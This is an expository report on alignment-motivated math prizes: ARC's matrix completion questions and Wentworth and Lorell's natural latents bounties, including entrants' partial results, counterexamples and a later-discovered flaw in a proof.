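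In a larger grid, checking the known entries in small groups is not always enough. Suppose four quantities all have variance 1. The first and second have covariance 1, as do the second and third, and the third and fourth, but the fourth and first have covariance 0. Each of these pairs is possible by itself. But the first three covariances force all four quantities to rise and fall together by the same amount, so the last covariance would have to be 1 as well. Small checks are enough for some patterns of known entries, and *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (2021) poses the problem of finding which ones. For the other patterns, an algorithm has to take account of the whole grid.

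### The two questions

In Question 1, ARC asks whether an algorithm can determine, in time Õ(nm), if a grid with m known entries, including the whole diagonal, has any positive semidefinite completion. Time Õ(nm) means that the number of steps grows no faster than n times m, ignoring powers of a logarithm. ARC would also accept a proof that the task is at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices, or as testing a full matrix for positive semidefiniteness.

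In Question 2, the solver starts with a full n×n matrix A and a list of m positions in the grid, with m at least proportional to n. The entry of AAᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of rows i and j of A, and AAᵀ is always positive semidefinite. Can an algorithm find, again in time Õ(nm), some positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in the listed positions, but not necessarily elsewhere?

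If n is 1,000 and m is 5,000, then nm is five million, whereas multiplying A by Aᵀ in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the comments on its announcement, ARC said the fastest algorithm it knew for Question 1 took about √m times as long as multiplying two full matrices. It guessed that most researchers would expect to be able to remove the √m, but thought that going faster than a full multiplication would take a fundamentally different approach.

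ARC let an algorithm wrongly accept a grid as long as the completed matrix had no eigenvalue below −ε, for a small number ε. Laurent (2000), in *Polynomial instances of the positive semidefinite and Euclidean distance matrix completion problems*, wrote that nobody knew whether the exact version, without this error allowance, belongs to NP, the class of problems for which one can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. *Euclidean distance geometry and applications* (2012) reported that this was still unknown, and added that the situation changes if one accepts approximate solutions.

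### Heuristic arguments and covariances

The questions came out of ARC's work on *heuristic arguments*. These arguments give a best estimate of a quantity without proving it, and new considerations can overturn them. Christiano and colleagues use the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 being prime were independent events, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. But when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence gives a badly wrong answer for x and x + 1, because one of the two is always even.

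Mathematicians often reason this way, but nobody has written down general rules for it. Based on a sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* estimates that a convincing argument of this kind could be found for more than 75% of them, though it warns against taking the figure too seriously. ARC wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. One requirement was that the estimator respect proofs, so that if someone proves a quantity cannot be negative, the estimate is not negative either.

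Covariances come up even in a very simple network that multiplies a list of random inputs by a matrix A to get n intermediate values, then multiplies those by a second matrix B to get its outputs. The variance of each output depends on the covariances between all the intermediate values, which are the entries of AAᵀ. Computing one covariance takes about n steps, so computing m of them takes about nm. An argument about this network is a list of the pairs of intermediate values whose covariances seem to matter. The estimator computes those covariances and guesses the others, and the guessing should not take much more than nm steps.

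The simplest guess is that every unknown covariance is zero, because the estimator has no evidence that those quantities are related. In the grid above, this sets c to 0 and gives X − 2Y + Z a variance of −1.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. For five quantities in a row, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, the same guess gives the alternating sum a variance of −2.2. A better guess is to multiply along the chain, giving a covariance of 0.81 for quantities two places apart, 0.729 for those three apart, and so on. The estimated variance is then about 1. ARC's paper gives a fast way to do this when the known pairs form a chain or a tree, but ARC did not know how to extend it to other patterns.

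ARC wanted to fill in the missing covariances so that no combination of the values could have a negative variance. It thought that replacing every negative estimate with zero was a poor answer, because this amounts to assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones. Question 2 is to find a filling that meets ARC's condition for the simple network. Question 1 leaves out A and is only to determine whether such a filling exists.

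### What readers made of them

ARC promised smaller prizes for partial progress and for anything that helped it solve the problems or realise it should give up on them. Winners could publish their results independently. If a result became a significant part of an ARC paper, ARC would invite the winner to be a coauthor. ARC expected few wrong answers, but said it might apply a higher standard to save time if it received more than five.

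The first thing readers found was a mistake in Question 1. The original wording did not say that the solver knows the diagonal. When a reader asked, ARC replied that this made no difference, since one could delete any row and column with an unknown diagonal entry. The idea was that setting the unknown entry high enough would always work. Another reader produced a 2×2 grid in which it does not:

| | X | Y |
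|---|---|---|
| X | ? | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |

Y has variance 0, so it never changes and cannot have a covariance of 1 with anything. No value for the question mark fixes this, yet deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which passes the test. ARC suggested a repair. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners of the ELK contest, showed that it also failed in some cases, though he thought the error in those cases would be within what ARC allowed. ARC then added the words "including the diagonal".

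One reader announced that Question 1 was very likely *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, which would have ruled out a fast algorithm under the usual assumptions. The reader cited *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint* (E.-Nagy, Laurent and Varvitsiotis, 2012), which proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a grid has a positive semidefinite completion of rank at most k, for any fixed k of 2 or more. A rank limit keeps all the arrows within a space of k dimensions, and ARC had set no such limit. The reader went back to the proof, saw that it did not carry over and withdrew the claim.

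Others solved easier versions. One gave a fast method for Question 2 that works if the diagonal entries need not match. Someone else pointed out that a solver who has A has time to compute extra entries of AAᵀ, and might choose them so that small checks are sufficient. This would work only if a few extra entries were always enough, which the commenter doubted. One reader spent about an hour on an idea and reported that it needed the slow step solvers were trying to avoid. Unlike many ELK entrants, these people could often tell without ARC's help that an answer was wrong.

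### How much precision costs

Jacob Stavrianos and Somsubhro Bagchi raised the objection that mattered most to ARC. The original terms allowed the running time to grow with the logarithm of the precision. For an answer accurate to one part in a million, a running time that grows like log(1/ε) increases by a factor of about 20, while one that grows like 1/ε increases by a factor of a million.

They considered a related task, finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. One approach repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the direction that belongs to the largest eigenvalue dominates. Each multiplication takes little computation because it uses only the nonzero entries, but the accuracy improves slowly, so the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Another approach repeatedly squares the matrix. This needs very few rounds, but the zeros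 soon disappear, and each round then takes as long as multiplying two full matrices.

The link to Question 1 is that one natural completion sets every unknown entry to zero. Checking whether that completion is positive semidefinite requires finding its smallest eigenvalue, and a simple shift turns this into a search for the largest. Stavrianos and Bagchi said that this suggested the difficulty of Question 1 but did not prove it. In the 3×3 grid, setting c to 0 fails the test although other values of c pass, so an algorithm for Question 1 might never need to examine the all-zero choice.

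ARC later agreed, commenting that it now strongly suspected that nobody could solve Question 1 with logarithmic dependence on ε. It would give a prize for an algorithm that ran in time O(mn/ε) and distinguished grids with no positive semidefinite completion from grids with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest. For anything in between, the algorithm could give either answer. In the 3×3 grid, setting c to 0.81 gives a ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue of about 0.025, so an algorithm working with ε = 0.01 would have to accept the grid. If both known entries were 1 instead of 0.9, c would also have to be 1, the smallest eigenvalue would be 0, and the algorithm could give either answer.

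ARC still welcomed a proof that no fast algorithm exists. It also kept the offer open until the end of September, longer than the three months it had planned. But it said it did not expect any new submission to win and would not recommend that anyone start work.

### The awards

The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, published on 20 December 2023, reported several useful submissions and no complete solution. ARC paid three partial prizes of $500 each.

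Stavrianos and Bagchi shared one for the analysis described above. Elad Hazan received another for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. The announcement does not describe the problem.

The third went to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to computing the *gamma-2 norm*. His reduction shows how to solve the problem using a method for computing this norm, so a fast method would have been progress. The announcement does not give his argument, but the arrows help explain the connection. The gamma-2 norm of a full grid of numbers is at most 1 if each row and each column can be assigned an arrow no longer than 1, so that every entry is the product of its row's arrow and its column's arrow (their lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them). Finding these arrows is itself a completion problem, because the products of row arrows with column arrows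 are known but the products of row arrows with one another are not.

### What ARC concluded

ARC's main conclusion was that the problems are hard and "there's probably not a simple solution we are overlooking". It guessed that polynomial dependence on ε was achievable but logarithmic dependence was not, and thought that even polynomial dependence would be challenging to achieve.

An unclaimed $5,000 prize makes a short solution much less likely but a long one only slightly less likely, because the money would have paid well for a few days spent writing down a known method but not for a year of new mathematics. ARC had posted the questions on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, before offering money, and the submissions from Hazan and Ben-David suggest that some people with the relevant knowledge saw them.

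Nobody fully solved the problems, but the partial answers gave ARC a reason for their difficulty. ARC described the contest as part of a year spent working out what to require of a heuristic estimator. At the start of 2023 it hoped for an estimator whose guesses about AAᵀ would always form a positive semidefinite matrix, but by December it no longer expected this. A more general requirement is that an estimator never give a negative value to something that a proof shows to be non-negative for every input. Eric Neyman of ARC had proved that no fast estimator can meet this requirement together with ARC's others unless two classes of problems called P and PP are equal, which few computer scientists believe.

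ARC therefore weakened its requirement. An estimator may fill in the missing covariances so that some combinations of the variables have negative variances, as long as nobody has pointed out those combinations. In the 3×3 grid, it could start by setting c to 0. If someone then asks about X − 2Y + Z and supplies the proof that a variance cannot be negative, the estimator must change the covariances it filled in so that the variance of this combination is at least zero. Other combinations may still have negative variances. ARC weakened the requirement before it developed the methods behind its 2026 contest.

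### After the bounty

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst posted an answer to the weaker version. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) treats both questions as *semidefinite programs*, problems of finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies a list of linear conditions.

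For Question 1, Angell looks for evidence that no completion exists. Suppose that c in the 3×3 grid were known to be 0. The weights 1, −2 and 1 would give a total of −1.2, which no positive semidefinite matrix can give, so the grid would have no completion. When c is unknown, the evidence can't depend on that entry. His algorithm starts with no evidence and tries to improve it in each round by finding the largest eigenvalue of a grid with m nonzero entries, which takes little compute. If it reaches a negative total, no completion exists. If it has found nothing after about 1/ε rounds, any evidence against a completion is weaker than ε.

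He gives the total time as Õ(nm/ε), or m/ε^{3/2} if that is smaller. For Question 2, a version that stores the answer in compressed form takes

Õ(n√m/ε² + min(nm/ε², m/ε^{5/2}))

This always produces a positive semidefinite matrix, and ε measures how far the matrix is from AAᵀ in the given positions. For a fixed ε, both results meet the running time ARC asked for.

However, the number of rounds also depends on a smoothing setting and on the steepness of the function the algorithm minimises, which Angell's formulas omit because he treats both as constants. The steepness depends on a penalty that must exceed the sum of the diagonal entries. That sum is n when every diagonal entry is 1, so the true running time may grow faster with n than the formulas suggest. His ε also measures the strength of the evidence against a completion, whereas ARC's revised offer used a ratio of eigenvalues. The paper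 is therefore a strong partial answer, but more work is needed to show that it meets either version of ARC's terms.

Angell's analysis casts some doubt on ARC's view that the weaker result would be challenging, because he mostly applied a solver that he and Andrew McCallum had published in 2023. If his analysis holds up, a fairly direct route to the weaker result existed while the bounty was open, but nobody submitted it.

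As of October 2026, neither question appears to have a published answer in its original form. Researchers continue to work on faster methods. *Maximal entropy in the moment body* (2025) uses grids with a known diagonal to test a new algorithm for deciding whether a completion exists, and compares its running time in seconds with that of an existing program. Such tests show how a method performs on the grids tried, whereas ARC asked for a guarantee that holds for any grid, even one chosen to make the algorithm fail.

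## The 2025 bounties on natural latents: the conjecture and the terms

In spring 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered two $500 bounties, each for proving one theorem. Wentworth had helped judge the AI Alignment Awards two years earlier. As with ARC's matrix questions, a mathematician could understand both problems without knowing anything about AI.

### When concepts translate

Both theorems bear on the broader question of when the concepts of one mind translate into those of another that models the same world. ELK entrants had met a version of this question, since a direct translator is possible only if something in the predictor corresponds to what people mean by a diamond. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two models can make identical predictions and have nothing in common inside. In practice, concepts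 do seem to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee this convergence.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how likely every combination is. Each explains the observations with a *latent*, a variable that neither of them observes directly. The latent must account for every connection between X₁ and X₂, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, a condition called *mediation*. Alice wants to be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he has chosen.

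Alice can be sure only if X₁ alone determines her latent and X₂ alone does too, a condition called *redundancy*. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn from it. X₁ must then determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Redundancy is also sufficient, because X₁ and X₂ are connected only through Bob's latent, so any information in both must also be in his latent.

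A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a container of gas, the temperature of the gas is a natural latent. You can determine the temperature from either part, and once you know it, knowing the state of one part gives you no further information about the other.

### Two kinds of natural latent

Most interesting latents meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell need a way to measure how far off they are. The *entropy* of Λ, written H(Λ) and measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value of Λ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that comes up heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because you can nearly always guess it. H(Λ|X₁) is the number of bits still missing once you have seen X₁, and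 the earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses it to measure how far X₁ falls short of determining Λ.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits you gain about one variable by learning another:

I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁) − H(X₁|X₂)

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the information you would still gain about X₂ by learning X₁ if you already knew Λ. It is zero if Λ explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂.

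A *stochastic* natural latent with error ε satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

A *deterministic* natural latent with error ε satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε

Both definitions require mediation but define redundancy differently. In the stochastic version, someone who has seen X₁ would learn almost nothing more about Λ from X₂, but may still know little about Λ. In the deterministic version, X₁ must nearly determine Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but not the other way round. Attaching an unrelated random number to a stochastic latent leaves its three errors unchanged, because neither X₁ nor X₂ gives any information about the number, but the same addition could stop a deterministic latent from meeting its definition.

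### A coin tossed in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their conditions with two batches of 1,000 tosses, X₁ and X₂, of the same coin. The coin's bias is unknown, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The bias is a stochastic natural latent. Once you know it, one batch gives no further information about the other, so the mediation error is zero. You can estimate the bias from a single batch to within about three percentage points. The other batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so ε is about 0.5. For comparison, the two batches share about 3.9 bits.

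But the bias is not a deterministic natural latent, because 1,000 tosses don't determine its sixth decimal place. H(Λ|X₁) grows without limit as the bias is specified to more decimal places.

The remedy is to throw the decimals away. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, and let the latent be the band that contains the bias. The approximate errors, in bits, are then:

| Number of bands | Mediation error | Bits about the band still missing after one batch |
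|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With two bands, the latent records only whether the coin favours heads or tails. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell which, but the latent leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. With 32 bands the connection almost disappears, but one batch often isn't enough to tell neighbouring bands apart. With 16 bands, both errors are about half a bit, no worse than the stochastic error of the exact bias. So for this coin, there is a deterministic latent about as good as the stochastic one.

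### The conjecture and the terms

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any two variables with a stochastic natural latent with error ε also have a deterministic one whose error is not much larger. They offered $500 for a proof.

When the errors are exactly zero, the proof is easy. Suppose I toss a coin to choose red or blue, then draw one card, X₁ and X₂, from each of two packs with backs of that colour. Each card shows the colour, and given the colour, the cards are independent. Whenever two variables have an exact natural latent, their values fall into separate blocks like these, and the block's label is a deterministic latent. Any other exact latent is this label with irrelevant randomness added. In the approximate case the blocks merge gradually, as the possible biases of a coin do, and there is no obvious place to put the boundaries.

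One reader illustrated the conjecture with a bathroom mirror in a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025; ∃ means "there exists"), a later post by Wentworth and Lorell. The temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. You can't determine the temperature from either observation, but if the conjecture is right, there is a cruder variable that you can nearly determine from either one. Wentworth and Lorell thought it would probably be whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures.

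Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because it would repair their theory. Their paper from a year earlier, which they called mediocre when they announced *Natural Latents*, was about stochastic latents. With these, Alice can be sure only that Bob's latent fixes the probabilities of hers. Even that required them to assume that the two latents are connected only through the environment, and to spend a section of the paper on which model their claims referred to. With deterministic latents, Bob's latent approximately determines Alice's, and the extra assumption is unnecessary. But deterministic latents are a narrower class, so just switching to them would have risked, as one of them put it, "assuming our way out of reality". A proof of the conjecture would show that they lose nothing by switching.

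The terms were short and set no deadline. A deterministic error of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, and anything much larger might be "a judgement call". The bound had to shrink to zero as ε did, with a possible exception for error that averages out over many systems. It also had to hold for large ε, so a formula that was accurate only for very small ε would not count. A proof could be as informal as Wentworth and Lorell's own posts. Wentworth and Lorell might also pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem.

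The problem was nearly formal by this report's definition. A stranger could check whether a proof was correct, but not whether one with a bound of 20ε would win the bounty.

### What readers tried

One of the first questions from readers was whether every stochastic latent is also a deterministic one if you allow a large enough error, and Wentworth and Lorell agreed that it is. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) gives two examples that work for any pair of variables. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂). So a deterministic latent always exists if the error can be large, and the conjecture is nontrivial only because it requires an error comparable to ε.

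The same reader had worked through an example with 32 coins, in which each coin had a five-digit binary label giving its bias and each batch had 200 tosses. The reader proposed keeping only the first digit, since the last digits are mostly noise. Wentworth and Lorell replied that one digit would not mediate nearly as well as the whole label, for the same reason that two bands are too few in the table above, but they called the approach a good angle of attack. A proof along these lines would have to show that, for every pair of variables, some cut-off keeps both kinds of error small. Another reader plotted the 32 coins and found that 200 tosses were too few to tell neighbours apart. This reader thought that made the problem interesting, because a million tosses would make it practically the exact case.

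Several readers then tried to find a general way to group the values of a latent. One worked on a small case, a coin that lands heads with probability k or 1 − k, each equally likely, tossed once for X₁ and once for X₂. The best simple latent is the coin's bias when k is close to 0, and a constant when k is close to one half, because the tosses are then nearly independent. The switch comes at about k = 0.08, where both choices have a largest error of about 0.40, twice the stochastic error of 0.20. The reader could not find a rule that switched at the right value of k, and wondered whether a proof that constructs the latent was feasible.

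Unlike the organisers of the earlier contests, Wentworth and Lorell worked on the problem alongside the entrants. They posted a technique for bounding the error that rounding introduces and notified two readers who were working on the problem, one of them Harwood. They also gave bad advice to a reader who proposed computing the new latent from X₁ and X₂ instead of from the old latent. They expected this to fail because some probabilities would become exactly zero and the errors would blow up. Readers questioned this, and one of the organisers later conceded the mistake.

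The most serious challenge came from a reader who searched for a counterexample by computer. The example has three hidden bits. X is 1 with probability 0.9. Z is a copy of X with probability 0.44, and otherwise a fresh draw with the same odds. Y is a fair coin toss. The two observed variables are A, which is X flipped whenever Y is 1, and B, which is Z flipped whenever Y is 1. As a stochastic latent, Y has an error ε of about 0.09 bits. The obvious deterministic candidates do much worse:

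| Latent | Largest deterministic error (bits) | Multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.47 | 5.1 |
| A copy of A | 0.47 | 5.2 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Whether A and B are both 1 | 0.24 | 2.6 |

The reader first posted the table without its last row and had not checked the arithmetic closely, though two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, had agreed on the numbers. Another reader found a false statement in the explanation, that A and B are independent once you know Y, and asked whether a person or a model had made the mistake. The first reader, who had used the models only to write code, took the blame. The first reader later confirmed the figures with handwritten code, but also reported the latent in the last row, which brings the error back within the range Wentworth and Lorell had said they would accept.

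The example therefore does not refute the conjecture. But the reader said it was easy to find other cases in which every latent on a longer list, including the one in the last row, had an error above 5ε. Such a search cannot rule out a better latent, but it does suggest that a factor of 2 or 3 might be too much to hope for when the three errors count separately. It also shows a limit of discarding digits, since Y is a single bit and has none to discard.

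Nobody had claimed the money by 22 August 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof and closed the bounty. They had spent most of the four months on the problem. Their proof later turned out to contain an error. Harwood and Gillen were about to start working on the bounty when it closed.

### The largest shared variable

On 6 May, two weeks after the first offer, Wentworth and Lorell had added a second. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) concerns what they call *redunds*. A variable Γ is a redund over X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies the stochastic redundancy conditions, whether or not it mediates:

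I(Γ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Γ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

They asked whether any two variables X₁ and X₂ have a *maximal redund*, Ω, which contains almost everything that any other redund contains. Ω has to meet three requirements, each with an error no larger than a small multiple of ε. It must be a redund. For every redund Γ, someone who knows Ω must learn almost nothing more about Γ from seeing X₁ and X₂. And X₁ and X₂ together must nearly determine Ω.

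In the exact case, the block label is again the answer. In the earlier example, the colour of the cards contains everything that both cards reveal. A proof for the approximate case would earn $500, and if its bounds were good enough, it would also settle the April conjecture and earn another $500. Wentworth and Lorell promised to consider dividing the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, to give entrants less reason to keep their progress to themselves.

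One reader found the offer tempting because they already knew the probability theory it required, the question was a single precise theorem, and apparently fewer than ten people had worked on it. It seemed like something a person with mathematical ability but no specialist knowledge might prove, which is roughly the kind of solver prizes are supposed to reach. The reader also asked how hard the organisers had already tried, and suggested honest reasons why they might not want to answer, such as the risk of discouraging people. The organisers explained at length why they wanted the theorem, but not how hard they had tried to prove it.

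After the question of what "approximately deterministic" meant had come up twice, Lorell posted a note to bounty hunters explaining that the variable's entropy given X₁ and X₂ must be very small, but not necessarily zero. The earlier post on deterministic latents had warned that this may differ from other natural readings, such as that some ordinary function gives the right value with high probability.

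Another reader proposed bundling all the redunds together as Ω. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this was the right idea for the exact case. In the approximate case, though, each redund can contain a little randomness of its own, so a bundle of very many redunds can contain a lot. A third reader sent a published impossibility result about shared information. They thought it did not apply directly, because Ω has to contain only what other redunds contain, and some shared information may not fit into any redund.

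A reader who had independently run into nearly the same problem was more pessimistic. Information theorists have an exact version of the idea, called Gács–Körner common information, but as far as this reader knew, they had found only special cases of a more general version. The reader first suggested testing the conjecture numerically, then thought of a counterexample.

Let X₁ be a list of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and let X₂ be a copy with a 1% chance of an error in each entry. Any single entry of X₁ is a redund with an error of 0.08 bits, because X₂ leaves that much uncertainty about it. Ω has to contain almost all of every such entry, and so almost the whole list. But X₂ leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each of the 1,000 entries, or about 80 bits in all. As the list gets longer, the error of Ω grows without limit, while ε stays at 0.08 bits.

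The reader noticed a gap, which is that Ω might be able to keep only the part of each entry that X₁ and X₂ share. The exact case suggests that it cannot. Every combination of an entry and its copy is possible, so they all lie in a single block, and no exact redund of X₁ and X₂ contains any information about them.

A later reader, Grisha Pochuev, posted a simpler construction in which X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁, except that with probability ε the whole copy is blank. Each entry is then a redund with error ε. If Ω still contains the list when X₂ is blank, its error is about ε times the length of the list, and Pochuev concluded that no fixed multiple of ε could bound the error. Ω could avoid this error by being blank whenever X₂ is, but it would then reveal whether X₂ is blank, which X₁ does not. The resulting error is about 8 times ε when ε is 1%, and about 21 times ε when ε is one in a million.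 The multiple keeps rising as ε shrinks, so Pochuev's conclusion appears to hold, although the error need not grow with the length of the list.

The May conjecture, as Wentworth and Lorell stated it, appears to be false. They had said they might pay something for a counterexample, but they do not appear to have announced a payment for either of the two. The reader who thought of the noisy copy suggested repairing the conjecture by allowing Ω a larger error when X₁ and X₂ share more information. The April conjecture could still be true, because it follows from the May conjecture but does not depend on it.

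## The natural latents conjecture after the bounty: a failed proof and a machine-checked one

Wentworth and Lorell closed their April bounty on 22 August 2025 with a proof of the conjecture, but about eight weeks later two readers found a mistake in it. In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture, which language models had written and a computer had checked.

### The proof that closed the bounty

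Wentworth and Lorell began by *resampling* the stochastic latent Λ, drawing a new latent Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds no information about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. They expected the other conditions to still hold approximately, because X₁ gave almost no information about Λ beyond what X₂ gave.

They then considered a latent at least as good as Λ′ for which reducing one error would increase another. While playing with the algebra, they were surprised to find that such a latent works like the exact case. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that any two values of this latent that can occur with the same X₂ give exactly the same probabilities for X₂. Merging these values doesn't increase any of the errors, and afterwards X₂ determines the latent. The argument shows that a suitable latent exists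 but not how to find it.

The constant in the final result came from the resampling step, which Wentworth and Lorell had already published as a separate theorem. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical searches had found nothing worse than about 8ε, which seemed to confirm the theorem.

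Wentworth and Lorell expected to abandon stochastic latents almost entirely and to base nearly all their later work on the result. They relied on it in their September 2025 paper, but later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

### The mistake

Each error in the definitions is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much worse predictions are on average when they use probabilities Q for something that really follows probabilities P. KL divergences are hard to combine, because a small divergence from P to Q and a small one from Q to R put no limit on the divergence from P to R. With an ordinary distance, the distance from P to R is at most the sum of the other two, so Wentworth and Lorell looked for a way to replace the divergences with distances.

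They first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability z and is blank otherwise, which multiplies every error by z. If the 9ε bound ever failed, it would therefore also fail for arbitrarily small errors, so they needed to prove it only for tiny ones. For tiny errors, they argued, a KL divergence is about twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The distribution of Λ′ is then three steps away from one that meets the remaining condition exactly. Each step is at most √ε in suitable units, so the whole path is at most 3√ε, and squaring this gives 9ε.

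But the approximation is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking reduces their difference without changing their ratio. If P makes a rare outcome ten times as likely as Q does, the outcome's true contribution to the divergence is about 1.5 times the approximate one. If the ratio is a thousand, the true contribution is about 3.2 times the approximate one, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

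A fire alarm gives a simple case in which the theorem fails. Let X₁ be whether there is a fire on a given day, X₂ whether the alarm rings, and Λ = X₁. Fires occur on one day in a million. The alarm always rings when there is a fire, and false alarms are as common as fires. X₁ determines Λ, so the redundancy error for X₁ is zero. X₂ leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ on the two days in a million when the alarm rings, so the larger redundancy error is two millionths of a bit.

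Suppose Λ′ is resampled from the alarm alone. When the alarm rings, Λ′ is equally likely to be "fire" or "no fire". On days without a fire, Λ′ is occasionally "fire", but only if the alarm rang, so someone who knows there is no fire can still learn about Λ′ from the alarm. This error is about ten millionths of a bit, five times the original. If fires happen one day in a trillion, the multiple is about 10, which breaks the bound, and it keeps growing as fires get rarer. (The theorem assumes that every combination has some chance of occurring, but giving the alarm a minute chance of missing a fire would barely change the figures.) The example shows that this method of proof fails, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the fire was a good deterministic latent to begin with.

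### How two readers found it

After the bounty closed, Harwood and Gillen decided to work through the published proof instead and improve its constant, as a project with the research group Dovetail. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

Harwood and Gillen had first found a numerical example that broke the bound. One of them was convinced that this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. The suspicion was reasonable, since nearly all the probability in these examples sits on one outcome and some of the others can have probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and dismissed them for the same reason. Harwood and Gillen recalculated with software that can keep as many digits as needed, found that it had a bug that sometimes lost precision, and switched to another program.

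Their first counterexample had a multiple just over 10, which left open whether a larger constant might work. With Lorell's help they strengthened it until the multiple had no limit. Wentworth and Lorell posted updates in the comments as they checked. At first they thought the flaw might not be fatal, but a few updates later they were more than 80% sure it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

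Other readers had congratulated them on the proof. One had called the shrinking step powerful but suspiciously like magic, and said everything else made sense. Harwood and Gillen were the first to question the proof further in public.

### What survived

Wentworth and Lorell first salvaged a weaker statement, with some help from a language model. If you force a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, its divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two original errors. The proof needed a bound on the divergence from the resampled distribution, which this statement did not provide.

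Lorell then tried measuring error with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average and whose square root obeys the triangle inequality. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025), he proved that with this measure resampling makes one error zero and leaves each of the others no larger than five times the sum of the original three. A reader suggested that the KL version had failed because a KL divergence is an average over only one of the two distributions, so a combination that is rare before resampling hardly counts in the assumption but may be common afterwards and count heavily in the conclusion. In the alarm example, Λ never indicates a fire when there isn't one, while Λ′ does so in half of all false alarms.

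Lorell was not sure whether to switch measures. KL divergence has a clear meaning: it measures how much worse predictions are when they use the wrong probabilities. This is the reason to expect different minds to prefer latents that keep it low. Harwood and Gillen saw no need to switch, because in all their searches the best deterministic latent had errors at most about twice those of the best stochastic one.

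They studied the smallest case most closely, in which X₁ and X₂ are single bits. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 11% of the time. A latent that copies X₁ has errors that add up to 0.50 bits, and so does a constant latent. If X₂ is a more accurate copy, copying X₁ is better, and if it is less accurate, the constant is better. The best stochastic latent they found is more likely to take the bits' shared value when they agree, and is a coin toss when they disagree. Its errors add up to about 0.275 bits, so the best deterministic latent has about 1.82 times as much total error. They found no larger ratio for other pairs of bits, and a long search over variables with three values each gave a ratio of about 1.79. They nearly proved that their stochastic latent is the best possible for fair bits. They showed that any small change to it makes it worse, but did not rule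 out that a very different latent could do better.

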